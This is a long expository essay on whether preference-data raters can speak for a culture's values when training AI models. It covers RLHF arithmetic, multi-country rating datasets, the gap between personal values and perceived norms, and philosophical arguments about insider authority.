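# Who can speak for a culture's values in the preference data used to train AI

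## How preference data carries a culture's values into an AI model

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers people judged better. Developers use them to train chatbots, and the people who make the judgments are called raters ("annotators" in many papers). Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." In one answer, the chatbot hopes that the user's faith will bring them strength. In the other, it says that healing takes time and doesn't mention religion. Both answers are kind and free of factual errors, but a rater has to pick one, and the choice will depend in good part on what the rater believes about death and comfort. The example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), in which a hypothetical developer has one group of users who want the spiritual reply and another who want the secular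 one.

Developers with users in many countries increasingly recruit raters to represent particular cultures, hoping that the trained model will suit people from those cultures. This assumes that the raters can speak for their cultures. The assumption matters because the raters' choices are used to train the model.

### From choices to training

The standard way to train a model on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's own answers, because comparing is much easier than writing an ideal reply, and for matters such as tone there may be no single ideal reply. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the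 reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score s_A and answer B has score s_B, then

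P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. Training runs the formula backwards, from observed choices to scores. If 64% of raters choose the faith answer, the gap that fits is

s_A − s_B = ln(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.58.

Only the difference between the two answers' scores is meaningful. Scores of 0.58 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 100.58 and 100, so the comparisons cannot show whether raters thought both answers were excellent or both were poor.

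The effect of a 0.58 gap on what users see also depends on τ, the weight of the penalty for drifting. Under the objective that Liu and colleagues give, the best attainable chatbot multiplies its original odds of producing A over B by e^(0.58/τ). If a chatbot gave the two answers equally often before training, it ends up giving the faith answer 64% of the time when τ = 1, in line with the raters, and more than 99% of the time when τ = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a light penalty can still turn a moderate majority among raters into near-uniform answers for users.

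### Why the mix of raters matters

The formula has no term for who the rater was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model.

In an invented example, religious raters choose the faith answer 90% of the time and secular raters choose it 25% of the time. A pool that is 60% religious then chooses it 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 25% = 64% of the time, the figure used above. If the pool is only 20% religious, the share falls to 38% and the gap to about −0.49. The secular answer now scores higher, although no rater's preferences have changed. The pooled gap of 0.58 also matches neither group, since religious raters alone would produce a gap of 2.20 and secular raters alone would produce one of −1.10.

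Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more concrete hypothetical case. A company builds a college-admissions assistant and asks its customers which answers help. Most of the customers are well off, so most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on these preferences makes the assistant mention the grant less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students lose information they need. A developer cannot always correct this afterwards. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a setting in which users have no group labels and may each supply only one comparison, so the developer cannot sort them into groups.

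Experiments with real raters support the arithmetic, though the effects are smaller than in the invented example. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany score answers to gender-related prompts, then trained separate models on equal amounts of data from different groups. In emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings were 5.0 percentage points ahead of those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' data were 4.7 points ahead of those trained on Black raters' data. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points ahead of those trained on men's. Group membership was still a loose guide to any one rater's judgment. Agreement on toxicity among members of the same group was between 0.33 and 0.44,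 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used an existing set of judgments and changed only whose counted. They selected 145 raters by a lottery designed to match US adults on seven attributes, including religion, education and age, and trained models on only those raters' judgments. They then compared the models against 75 principles that a representative American panel had written separately. Under all six ranking methods they used, models trained on the 145 raters' judgments matched those principles more closely than models trained on the whole pool's.

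### PRISM and its successors

Work of this kind needs data that link each rating to the person who gave it. An early multi-country dataset of this type was PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each about their background, guiding beliefs and how they wanted AI to behave. Of these, 1,396 held a total of 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants could choose any topic for some conversations; for others, they were told to discuss something that mattered to their values or something that people at home would argue about. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 linked to the participant's profile.

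The ranking of the 21 models changed with the raters' region. One model dropped seven places when only participants in Asia counted, and another rose seven when only those in Africa did. Some of these shifts will be noise, since Kirk and colleagues also found that samples of 100 people give unstable rankings. Their simulation on the US sample is stronger evidence. They let randomly drawn groups of 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were White, the rest of the population tended to get a model it liked less than the one a representative group of 100 would have chosen.

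PRISM's participants all speak English and are disproportionately White, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 65% of them are White and over 40% are British or American.

Larger datasets have followed. Zhang and colleagues released 233,319 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, after finding that models by default offer raters too narrow a range of answers. Agarwal and colleagues used language models instead of raters to generate about 500,000 comparisons for 20 countries, based on people's answers to a values survey. For a smaller dataset, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They asked participants to state which values should take priority in a situation, because a choice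 between answers is ambiguous on its own. A rater may pick the faith answer out of conviction or because it is better written.

### Culture, values and the survey map

A 1952 count found 164 definitions of "culture". Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, find that most definitions describe a fairly stable set of values, beliefs, norms, traditions and artefacts that a population shares. A value is what a person considers important or right, while a norm is what a community expects of its members, who risk disapproval if they break it. A person can recognise a norm and disagree with it. For example, a widow may want to grieve alone (a personal value) while knowing that her neighbours expect forty days of visitors (a perceived norm).

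AI researchers rely heavily on the World Values Survey to compare countries. The survey has run in waves since 1981 and reached more than 120 countries, and its eighth wave has been under way since January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. Its joint dataset with a sister project in Europe covers 2017 to 2022 and holds answers from over 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Interviewers mostly work face to face with nationally representative samples. They ask, for example, whether children should learn independence or obedience, and how much family, work and leisure matter.

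The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two scales, and the Inglehart-Welzel map places each country by its average on both. The scale from traditional to secular-rational values measures the influence of religious doctrine, so it covers the choice between a faith answer and a secular one. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the scale from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from obligations to kin in planning their lives. Countries have kept much the same positions relative to one another for four decades, while growing prosperity and education have moved populations towards the secular and self-expressive corner. The survey's own announcement calls that movement "emancipatory moral progression", which is a judgement about which values are better. The map's makers therefore do not regard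 the directions on it as neutral, which matters to anyone who would use it as a neutral target for training.

A country's point on the map is an average, and people within the country vary widely around it. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used a different, older set of value scales devised by Geert Hofstede, and found that about 80% of the variation in values lies within countries. If scores are bell-shaped with the same spread everywhere, and two countries' averages lie a typical distance apart (one standard deviation of the country averages), a random person from the higher-scoring country will outscore a random person from the lower-scoring one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Zhang and colleagues studied how 15,000 people in five countries chose between AI answers, and also found that every country had a substantial share of its people in each quarter of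 the map.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend national averages against this criticism in *On "Nationology"* (2021). They argue that culture is collective by definition, so individual differences are beside the point, and that averaging removes random variation to leave a nation's central tendency. Some evidence supports them. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 survey respondents from each of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe) and trained a simple classifier to predict a person's country from all of that person's answers together. It was right 89% of the time, against 20% by chance. National patterns are therefore real, even though a single answer reveals little about a person's nationality and one person's view on a single question may be a poor guide to the national average.

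It is also unclear whether the nation is the right unit. Recorded country of birth or residence is a proxy for membership in a culture. Taras and colleagues point to Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. An average of Nigerian values can be calculated, but it may not describe any community its members would recognise.

### What "authoritative" can mean

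When a developer treats a rater as an authoritative source on a culture's values, the word can cover three separate claims.

Raters have one kind of authority because they know their own values. A rater who says she would prefer an answer that draws on faith when grieving is reporting on herself, and nobody else is obviously better placed to do that. The question "Which answer do you prefer?" relies only on this kind of authority.

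A stronger claim is that the rater has epistemic authority over the community, meaning that her word is good evidence of the values of people who were never asked. Agarwal and colleagues relied on this authority when they asked 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country. A person can describe her own values accurately and still misjudge her neighbours' values, which is why psychologists measure the two separately. In *On being better than average in values*, 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia answered a questionnaire about their own values and then answered the same items for most other people.

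The remaining claim concerns standing, the right to be consulted or to decide. People can have standing without being well informed, just as citizens can vote without passing an economics exam. Kirk and colleagues mean something like this when they describe participation in PRISM as a matter of justice, which they treat separately from whether a rater's social position affects the "epistemic legitimacy" to define harm. They also concede that the participation is limited, since raters seldom share in the profits.

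Each of these claims can be true without the others. A foreign anthropologist who has spent twenty years in a town may predict what its mourners want better than a teenager who grew up there, and still have no right to decide how a chatbot should address them. A developer who collects personal preferences and publishes them as "what the culture values" is treating people's knowledge of themselves as evidence about others. Even when fairness requires inviting a community's members to take part, they may not describe the community accurately.

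A rater might have lived in Lagos until she was twelve, then gone to school and university in Toronto, and think of herself as Yoruba. She is an insider, meaning a person who identifies with a culture and has sustained experience of living in it, and one who was educated abroad. Does identifying as Yoruba make her a reliable source on what other Yoruba people value, and on which subjects? Does it give her a right to be consulted, or to decide, on their behalf? Do her years in Toronto weaken either claim, strengthen it, or make no difference?

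## Deciding whether to record what people value or what they think is expected

Whether the woman from Lagos and Toronto is a reliable source depends partly on what a developer asks her. The developer has to decide before recruiting anyone whether to ask about her own values, the norms she perceives among other Yoruba people, or both, because the choice changes who is worth recruiting.

### How the question changes who is authoritative

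When a developer asks for personal values, each rater speaks only for herself. The developer learns about the community by combining many raters' answers, so the result depends on how well the sample represents that community. A village elder's answer counts the same as a teenager's.

When the developer asks for perceived norms, raters report on other people, and some do this more accurately than others. A rater may describe a custom well despite disliking it, or may hold entirely typical values with little idea of how typical they are.

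Adding raters helps more when they report their own values than when they report what they think is expected. With personal values, chance errors shrink as a random sample grows. With perceived norms, all the raters are estimating the same thing, say the share V of the community that holds some view. Suppose rater i's guess is V + b + e_i, where b is a bias that all the raters share, such as a mistaken belief about their neighbours, and e_i is that rater's own error. In a large sample the individual errors cancel out, but the average guess is still V + b, so recruiting more raters does not remove the shared bias.

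Asking raters what they prefer and asking what they think most people in their community prefer can train a model in opposite directions. In an invented example, 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A, but 60 of the 100 believe that most people in their community prefer answer B. If the developer asks which answer they prefer, 80% choose A, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores A higher than B by ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39. If the developer asks which answer most people in their community would prefer, only 40% choose A, and A scores 0.41 lower than B.

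A vague instruction such as "choose the better answer for your culture" leaves each rater to decide whether to give their own view or guess at other people's. Yao and colleagues point out that existing collections of cultural data do not separate the two. Nobody can tell afterwards which one a rating expresses.

### How Re³Culture separates the two

Yao and colleagues' own dataset, Re³Culture (October 2026), separates what people value from what they think is expected. Its participants in four Asian countries (924 people, by the paper's count of the data files) answered from two perspectives. For the perceived-community perspective, the researchers told them to report the values, norms and practices they believed their community broadly recognises or expects today, even where they disagreed, and to rely on what they had observed in the present, not on stereotypes. For the personal perspective,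 they were to report what they themselves considered important or appropriate, not what they took to be the mainstream position.

Participants began with two established values questionnaires, answering each item once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. They then picked questions they thought would bring out their culture's values. For each question, they ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid, first from the community's perspective and then from their own.

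One participant in Singapore chose the question of whether a person should stay in the background and not seek the spotlight. From the community's perspective, the participant ranked modesty and restraint in public first, and said people should not choose the background but should stay humble about their successes. From the personal perspective, the participant ranked rewarding competence first, left modesty out, and said nobody should ever be forced into the background.

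For each country, Yao and colleagues averaged participants' personal answers and compared them with the same people's average description of their community. Because the same people gave both, a difference could not come from who was in the sample. The two profiles were similar but distinct, both on the two questionnaires and in the answers to the chosen questions.

The questionnaires are the better evidence for this gap. On the chosen questions, participants always gave the community's answer first, which may have encouraged them to make their own answer different. Reviewers also failed a participant's work if more than 80% of it was highly similar across the two perspectives. That rule catches people who copy one answer into both boxes, but it also penalises anyone who honestly agrees with the community, so it may have widened the gap. Reviewers did not apply this rule to the questionnaires.

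Yao and colleagues caution that raters asked about perceived norms may report the most visible ones, miss views that are harder to see, or repeat stereotypes. Their answers may also be out of date, because a shared idea of what everyone thinks takes time to form and can lag behind people's own changing priorities. Personal values have a different drawback. Averaging them mixes values the community shares with individual preferences, and separating the two takes further work.

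Reviewers tried to limit the stereotypes by sending back community answers that clearly clashed with their own understanding of mainstream values. This can remove careless answers, but it cannot correct mistakes that reviewers and participants share.

### When most people misjudge most people

People can share large mistakes about what others think. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. They brought the men together in groups of about 30 from the same area, so that the average man knew 15 of the 29 others. Each man said anonymously, on his phone, whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many of the others agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

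87% of the men agreed. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low. If the 500 had been a random sample of young married men, the 87% figure would typically have been off by about 1.5 percentage points by chance. A sample of 5,000 would have reduced that to about half a point, but it would not have reduced the 24-point error in the guesses. The men's own opinions also affected their guesses. Supporters guessed on average that about 19 of the others agreed, and opponents guessed about 13.

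The men might have overstated their own support to please the researchers. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national online survey of about 1,500 young married men, in which 82% agreed with the statement and 92% underestimated the others' agreement. Some respondents saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported, while others saw the same list with the statement on women's work added. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the level of support without any man revealing his view, and it came to 80%, close to the share who agreed openly.

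Bursztyn and colleagues interpret the pattern as pluralistic ignorance, a term from the 1930s for when most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. People who expect disapproval keep quiet, and others take their silence as agreement with the supposed norm, so the false belief survives. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. The guesses in the room in Riyadh only partly fit the strict definition, since 63% is still a majority. But when interviewers telephoned months later, men who had never seen the true figures guessed on average that only 44% of their neighbours would agree.

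In this case, people misjudged what others thought more because they rarely discussed the subject than because they were slow to notice a recent change. An earlier survey, from 2010–2011, already found 79% support among Saudi men of the same ages. In a separate national survey, men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives were nearly right on average, while men who rarely discussed it were far off. Developers should therefore be most wary of perceived norms on subjects people avoid discussing.

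The false belief also affected what the men did. Bursztyn and colleagues showed the true figures to a randomly chosen half of the 500, then offered every man either a $5 gift card or a place for his wife on a job-matching service. Among the men, 23% of those who had not seen the figures and 32% of those who had chose the service. Three to five months later, 6% of the uninformed men and 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home. By then, 7% of the uninformed men's wives and 9% of the informed men's wives were working outside the home, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

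In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Telling women about the 82% support raised the share who chose the malls by 15 percentage points, from a base of 18%.

The error does not necessarily extend to related questions. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimate but found markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's work affects the family.

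The problem extends beyond Saudi Arabia. In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 66,214 people in nationally representative samples from 60 countries. In every country, a majority supported women's freedom to work outside the home, and people underestimated that support. More than 80% of men in Tanzania and Turkey were in favour, yet people in both countries believed that most men were not.

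People both underestimated and overestimated support for giving women priority for leadership jobs. More than 90% of South African men supported such a policy, but South Africans thought only a minority of men did. Canadians thought almost 70% of Canadian women supported it, but most did not. A developer therefore cannot correct data on perceived norms by applying a fixed adjustment, or by assuming that people always overestimate how traditional their neighbours are.

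Bursztyn and colleagues attribute most of the error to people overestimating how common the minority view is and exaggerating the difference between men's and women's views. Alessandra Voena, one of the researchers, adds in the Stanford King Center's *Surprising insights from a global study on perceptions of gender norms* that people take a while to learn that views have changed. Across countries, perceived support still rose with actual support, though by less than one point for each extra point. Raters' reports may therefore show which of two countries is more supportive while misstating the level of support in each.

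### Perceptions as part of the culture

Some cultural psychologists would object to treating these beliefs only as errors. Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues (2010) argue in *Intersubjective Culture* that people's shared beliefs about what is widespread in their group are part of the culture, even when those beliefs do not match what people privately value. On this view, called the intersubjective approach, a competent member of a culture has a good working theory of what others know and expect, even if their own values are unusual.

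The main argument for recording what people think is expected is that they often act on it. In a survey that Chiu and colleagues cite, most Japanese respondents wanted to be independent but expected other Japanese people to put more weight on interdependence, meaning ties and obligations to others. Someone who expects envy and disapproval will avoid showing off, even if he wants to stand out. If everyone behaves this way, nobody gains by being the first to stop, so the expectation persists. A model trained only on private wishes might advise a newcomer to advertise his achievements, which would expose him to envy and disapproval.

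*Culture as Common Sense* (Zou, Tam and colleagues, 2009) likewise proposes that culture affects people through what they think everyone believes. In the study's data, Poles and Americans endorsed individualist and collectivist values to the same extent. Yet Poles expected their compatriots to lean towards collectivism, while Americans expected theirs to lean towards individualism. On this point, the two countries would have differed clearly in a dataset of perceived norms but not in one of personal values.

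Perceptions of others sometimes predict behaviour where self-reports do not. Chiu and colleagues cite a comparison of countries in which people's views of their compatriots' conscientiousness predicted the speed of postal workers and the accuracy of clocks, but people's ratings of their own conscientiousness did not. In other research they review, perceived values predicted conformity and traditional behaviour, while personal values predicted helping others, concern for people in general, and self-directed choices.

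Chiu and colleagues also answer the charge that such perceptions are mere stereotypes, noting that they usually match a country's institutions. People living under individualistic institutions, for example, see their compatriots as individualistic. This shows that the perceptions have some basis in social life, but not that they are accurate about what people think. In Saudi Arabia, the custom that gives husbands the final word on their wives' work fits the perceived norm well, but most of the husbands privately supported women's freedom to work.

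The Riyadh experiment supports the intersubjective approach as an account of behaviour, since men acted differently once their beliefs about other men changed. It also shows that a shared belief can influence behaviour even when it is false. Some shared beliefs can't be false in this way. If everyone in a town believes that guests should take off their shoes, then guests should, because the rule consists only of that shared expectation. But a shared belief that most men oppose women's employment can be wrong, because it is a claim about the men's actual opinions.

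### What to record for etiquette, moral advice and safety

For questions of etiquette, a developer should record what raters think is expected, because a user who asks what to bring to a house of mourning wants to know how other people will react. The most useful raters are people who regularly attend such occasions, whatever they think of the customs. To catch outdated rules, the developer can also ask raters whether they would personally mind if a guest broke the rule. If almost nobody would, the rule may persist only because people think others care about it, and the model should not present it as strict.

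Preference data for moral advice should record what people value, with what they think is expected recorded separately. Suppose a husband in Riyadh asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong for his wife to take a job. A model trained on perceived norms might warn him that other men would disapprove. Most would not, so the warning would help sustain a false belief. With both records, the model could tell him that most young married men support women's freedom to work and that most of them underestimate how many others agree. Perceived norms are still worth recording because he may need to know what his relatives are likely to expect.

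Asking raters for their personal values can still capture the view, held in many communities, that a good person does what others expect. A rater who believes this can, for example, rank her parents' wishes above her own. This weakens the objection that asking for personal values favours individualist cultures. A more serious limit is that personal values show what a community's members endorse, and a majority can endorse something cruel.

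For safety ratings, in which raters judge whether an answer is harmful or offensive, the developer should record personal judgments and link each one to the rater who made it. A rater who says an answer demeans her is describing its effect on her. If the developer instead asks whether most people in her country would find the answer offensive, an insult aimed at a small minority may pass because most people are not its target. Under pluralistic ignorance, the same question can also lead to needless refusals, because raters who overestimate their neighbours' disapproval will mark harmless answers as unacceptable.

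Perceived norms belong in safety ratings when the danger to the user comes from other people. Someone who asks how to tell his family that he has left their religion may face violence. Raters who know the community can help judge that risk, even if they see nothing wrong with leaving.

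## Whether belonging to a culture makes someone an authority on its values

Developers who treat what a rater says as evidence about a community assume that belonging to a culture makes someone a good source on it. One argument for this is that insiders have evidence outsiders lack, another is that people in some social positions notice things others miss, and a third is that a community's norms consist partly of its members' attitudes. These arguments support relying on different people, and none shows that every insider is an authority on everything in the culture.

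### What insiders have seen

The argument from evidence is the simplest:

1. People who live in a culture observe what others there do, praise, mock and punish, at home as well as in public.
2. Outsiders have made few of these observations.
3. Someone with more and better evidence on a question is usually more reliable about it.
4. Therefore insiders are usually more reliable than outsiders about what the culture values.

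Franz Boas, a founder of American anthropology, similarly thought that material recorded by a trained local informant would reveal people's thoughts more authentically than a visitor's notes would.

The argument is generally sound, but nobody observes a whole culture. The woman from Lagos and Toronto has seen her own family's funerals and her own school's discipline, but she may never have attended a Yoruba Muslim wedding or lived in a farming village. Most of what she has seen involves people connected to her, who probably resemble her. The argument supports her authority on the subjects and circles she knows. For example, Saudi men who often discussed women's work judged other men's views on it far more accurately than Saudi men who rarely did.

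The claim that outsiders lack evidence also has exceptions. A foreign nurse who has spent fifteen years in a hospice in Ibadan has watched more Yoruba families face death than most Yoruba people have. Insiders hear things that a stranger would not, such as family jokes and quarrels, but outsiders can also learn things that insiders have not, as when the men in Riyadh revealed in an anonymous survey something their own neighbours did not know about them. On this argument, two people who have made the same observations are equally good sources, whatever culture they identify with.

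### What people in weak positions notice

Standpoint theory holds that people with little power can be better placed than others to understand some parts of social life. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole give the example of someone who wants to know whether an organisation is racist. Any member could offer an opinion, but members of colour are most likely to have experienced any racism there.

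The idea goes back to Karl Marx, who thought that workers were better placed than owners to recognise exploitation. Feminist philosophers later extended it to women. Nancy Hartsock argued that women could more easily see that male dominance was socially enforced rather than natural, because they were punished for departing from their role, while men could more easily accept explanations that benefited them.

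For a culture's norms, the argument runs:

1. A person's place in a hierarchy affects what that person experiences, and so what he or she can notice.
2. People constrained by a norm experience its enforcement, which the people who benefit from it can easily overlook.
3. Therefore constrained members can know things about the norm that better-placed members and outsiders usually miss.

In a household where the daughter-in-law eats last, her father-in-law may sincerely report that the family values harmony and that everyone is content, but she knows what happens when she sits down early. Both are insiders, but if authority comes from having to live under a norm, she has more of it than he does. That argument therefore does not support treating insiders in general as authorities. A developer who accepted it and recruited five Indian raters would also need to know whether any of them had ever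 had to eat last.

Wylie (2003) argues in *Why Standpoint Matters* that a workable standpoint theory must not claim, as critics often say it does, that members of a group share some essence or that oppressed people automatically know better. Wylie distinguishes a social location, which a person occupies, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about how power affects what they and others know. Tilton and Toole describe this as work done collectively by people in a similar position. A rater who works alone through a queue of paired answers has a location, but the job gives her little chance to develop a standpoint. To get that kind of insight, a developer would need to recruit from groups that already discuss these matters, or let raters talk to each other before they rate.

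If insight comes from effort, it is unclear why a privileged person couldn't make the same effort. Some theorists answer that a marginal position is necessary but not sufficient for the insight. Tilton and Toole reject this because it would mean that everyone else faces inescapable limits on what they can know about oppression and has to defer to marginalised people, adopting their judgments as their own. They contrast this with deference to climate scientists, whose conclusions a layperson could in principle reach with enough work. They also argue that habitual deference keeps privileged people from learning to look for evidence and ask critical questions. They conclude that standpoint theory calls for including marginalised people in an inquiry, not deferring to them.

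Some claims for the theory are broader. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* quotes Sandra Harding's view that research starting from women's lives gives a less distorted account of men's lives too. That may be true of how men exercise power, but is less likely to be true of their private opinions. In the 60-country study of gender norms, people erred partly by exaggerating the difference between men's and women's views. Wylie leaves open which features of a person's position matter for a given inquiry. For example, a rater's caste could matter a great deal for questions about who may cook for whom, but hardly at all for whether a work email should open with a joke.

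### What members cannot all get wrong

The argument from shared attitudes gives a community an authority that outsiders cannot match:

1. A social norm exists in a community only if enough members hold certain attitudes, such as expecting others to comply and disapproving when they don't.
2. When enough members do hold these attitudes, the norm exists, and no further fact could show otherwise.
3. Therefore the members together settle what their norms are, in a way that they could never settle the age of the Earth.

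A visiting astronomer can correct a whole town about the distance to the Sun, but not about whether guests there should take off their shoes.

Although the members settle the matter together, any one of them can be wrong about it. Let a_i be 1 if member i disapproves of shoes indoors and 0 if not. In a town of N people, the share who disapprove is

V = (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_N) / N,

and the norm exists if V is high enough. All the attitudes together fix V, but each member has direct knowledge of only one of them. In a town of 50,000, one person's attitude changes V by at most 0.002 percentage points. She has to infer the rest from what people say and do, as an outsider would, though usually with more to go on.

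Even the members of a group can all misjudge its values. The men in Riyadh underestimated their group's support for women working, although that support consisted of their own opinions.

One member's view is still some evidence of what the community thinks. Suppose a developer has no idea what share of a community approves of a practice, treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and asks one member chosen at random. If that member approves, the probability that most members approve rises from 50% to 75%. It reaches 87.5% if a second random member also approves, and about 99% if fifteen out of twenty do. A developer can therefore learn a lot about which side has the majority from a few randomly chosen members, but a volunteer who identifies with the culture is not chosen at random.

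Builders of cultural benchmarks for AI often overlook the difference between a community and one of its members. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 benchmarks and criticised most of them for assuming that a few annotators can represent a group's norms. They argue that one annotator's choices show that person's own relationship with a tradition.

The argument also applies only to norms that consist of shared attitudes. If a community takes a scripture as its standard, every member could misread it, which is one reason scholars claim special authority. Establishing what the norms are also leaves open whether they are good.

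### Merton on insiders and outsiders

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972) when some American scholars were calling for a "black social science". He argues that groups tend to claim special access to certain kinds of knowledge when social conflict deepens. The strong form of this claim, which he calls the Insider doctrine, is that outsiders' place in society makes them incapable of gaining this knowledge. The opposing Outsider doctrine is that outsiders know better because they are detached. Developers rely on something like the Outsider doctrine when they assume that their own staff can write neutral instructions for every country.

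Merton thinks that both doctrines fail because each person occupies many social positions at once, which he calls a status set. The woman from Lagos is Yoruba, and she may also be a Christian, an engineer, a mother and the daughter of a trader. If only Yoruba people can understand Yoruba life, the same reasoning implies that only Yoruba women can understand the lives of Yoruba women, and so on for Yoruba Christian women. Ten yes-or-no statuses give 1,024 combinations, so the doctrine, applied to every status, would leave each person able to speak only for herself.

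Some statuses matter more than others, but which ones depends on the subject, and a developer has to find that out case by case. A Yoruba mother may know more about how people discipline children from being a mother than from being Yoruba. Merton argues that insiders and outsiders make distinct contributions, and that social knowledge grows through exchange between them. His argument allows for insiders having a real advantage, though not a monopoly on knowledge.

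### How insiders can misread their own culture

Insiders see only part of their culture, and they can also misunderstand the part they see. Much of the anthropological evidence used to support moral relativism consists of reports that a certain culture holds a certain value. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that such reports involve interpretation at every stage. Anthropologists interpret what informants say, and the informants are themselves interpreting the practices they grew up with, so being familiar with a practice is not enough to establish which value it expresses.

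In a hypothetical region, a bride's family pays the groom's family a large sum. The bride's father calls it generosity, and the bride calls it a price. Her aunt, a local historian, finds that the sums were small until salaried jobs made some grooms scarce. All three are insiders who agree on who pays whom and how much, but they disagree about what the payment means. The father also has a reason to prefer his account. Moody-Adams uses the term "affected ignorance" for choosing not to know what one can and should know, and insiders who benefit from a practice have more opportunity for it than anyone else.

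Participants can misread their own practice, even if its meaning depends on how they understand it, as a defender of insider authority might argue. The participants in this example disagree with one another, and any of them might later decide that she had been wrong. The meaning therefore depends, at most, on what participants would accept after comparing their accounts, which no single rater can report. Raters are more reliable when they describe what people do than when they explain which value lies behind it.

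### The package picture of cultures

Anyone who asks "What does your culture value?" also assumes that the culture has one set of values to report. The philosopher Uma Narayan criticized this assumption in a 2000 essay, which the feminist network Women Living Under Muslim Laws (WLUML) reprinted in 2004 as *Undoing the ‘package picture’ of cultures*. In the "package picture", cultures are sealed off from one another, each with its own distinctive contents. Narayan argues that cultures are less separate and their contents more mixed than people assume, and that politics affects what those contents are.

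Cultural labels have a history. The ancient Greeks did not think of themselves as part of "western culture", and the label "Indian culture" is connected with the British unification of many territories into British India. British rulers described Indians as spiritual to suggest that they were unready for self-rule, and many Indian nationalists adopted the description as proof of their culture's superiority. An Indian rater who says today that her culture values spirituality may be repeating a stereotype that both British rulers and Indian nationalists found useful. *Theories of Culture Revisited* similarly criticizes anthropology's habit of putting cultures in separate compartments, noting that Bob Marley's dreadlocks and kung fu videos were part of contemporary culture in the Solomon Islands.

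Narayan also describes "selective labelling", in which powerful members of a group decide which changes count as betraying the culture. In Sierra Leone, people gave up nearly all the rites and training that used to precede female circumcision because they no longer had the time, money or social infrastructure for them. They kept the cutting, which many still regard as crucial to "preserving tradition". Critics of the cutting risk being called traitors or Westernised, though nobody calls it a betrayal to drop the training. A rater who names cutting as a core value of her culture may be accurately reporting the outcome of this process. The developer would then learn what dominant members protect, but not how much women in the community value it.

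This criticism is compatible with the statistical differences between countries that Agarwal and colleagues found with their classifier. Countries can differ on average without each having a uniform and separate set of values. Narayan's point is that people often disagree sharply with others who share their cultural label and agree with people who don't. An Indian feminist and an American feminist, for example, may judge a practice the same way and be opposed by conservatives in both countries. Raters can more easily answer a narrower question about which people in the community hold a view on a given subject and who there disagrees with them.

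### What happens when people judge their own country

If insiders see different parts of a culture and interpret them differently, they should often disagree about it. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found less agreement when people judged situations in their own country than when they judged situations elsewhere. Their framework, PACT, uses scenarios in which someone's preference conflicts with a local custom. For the human part of the study, they recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, a paid research platform, and collected 4,098 valid judgments of 63 scenarios. Each scenario was set in the participant's own country, a nearby one or a distant one.

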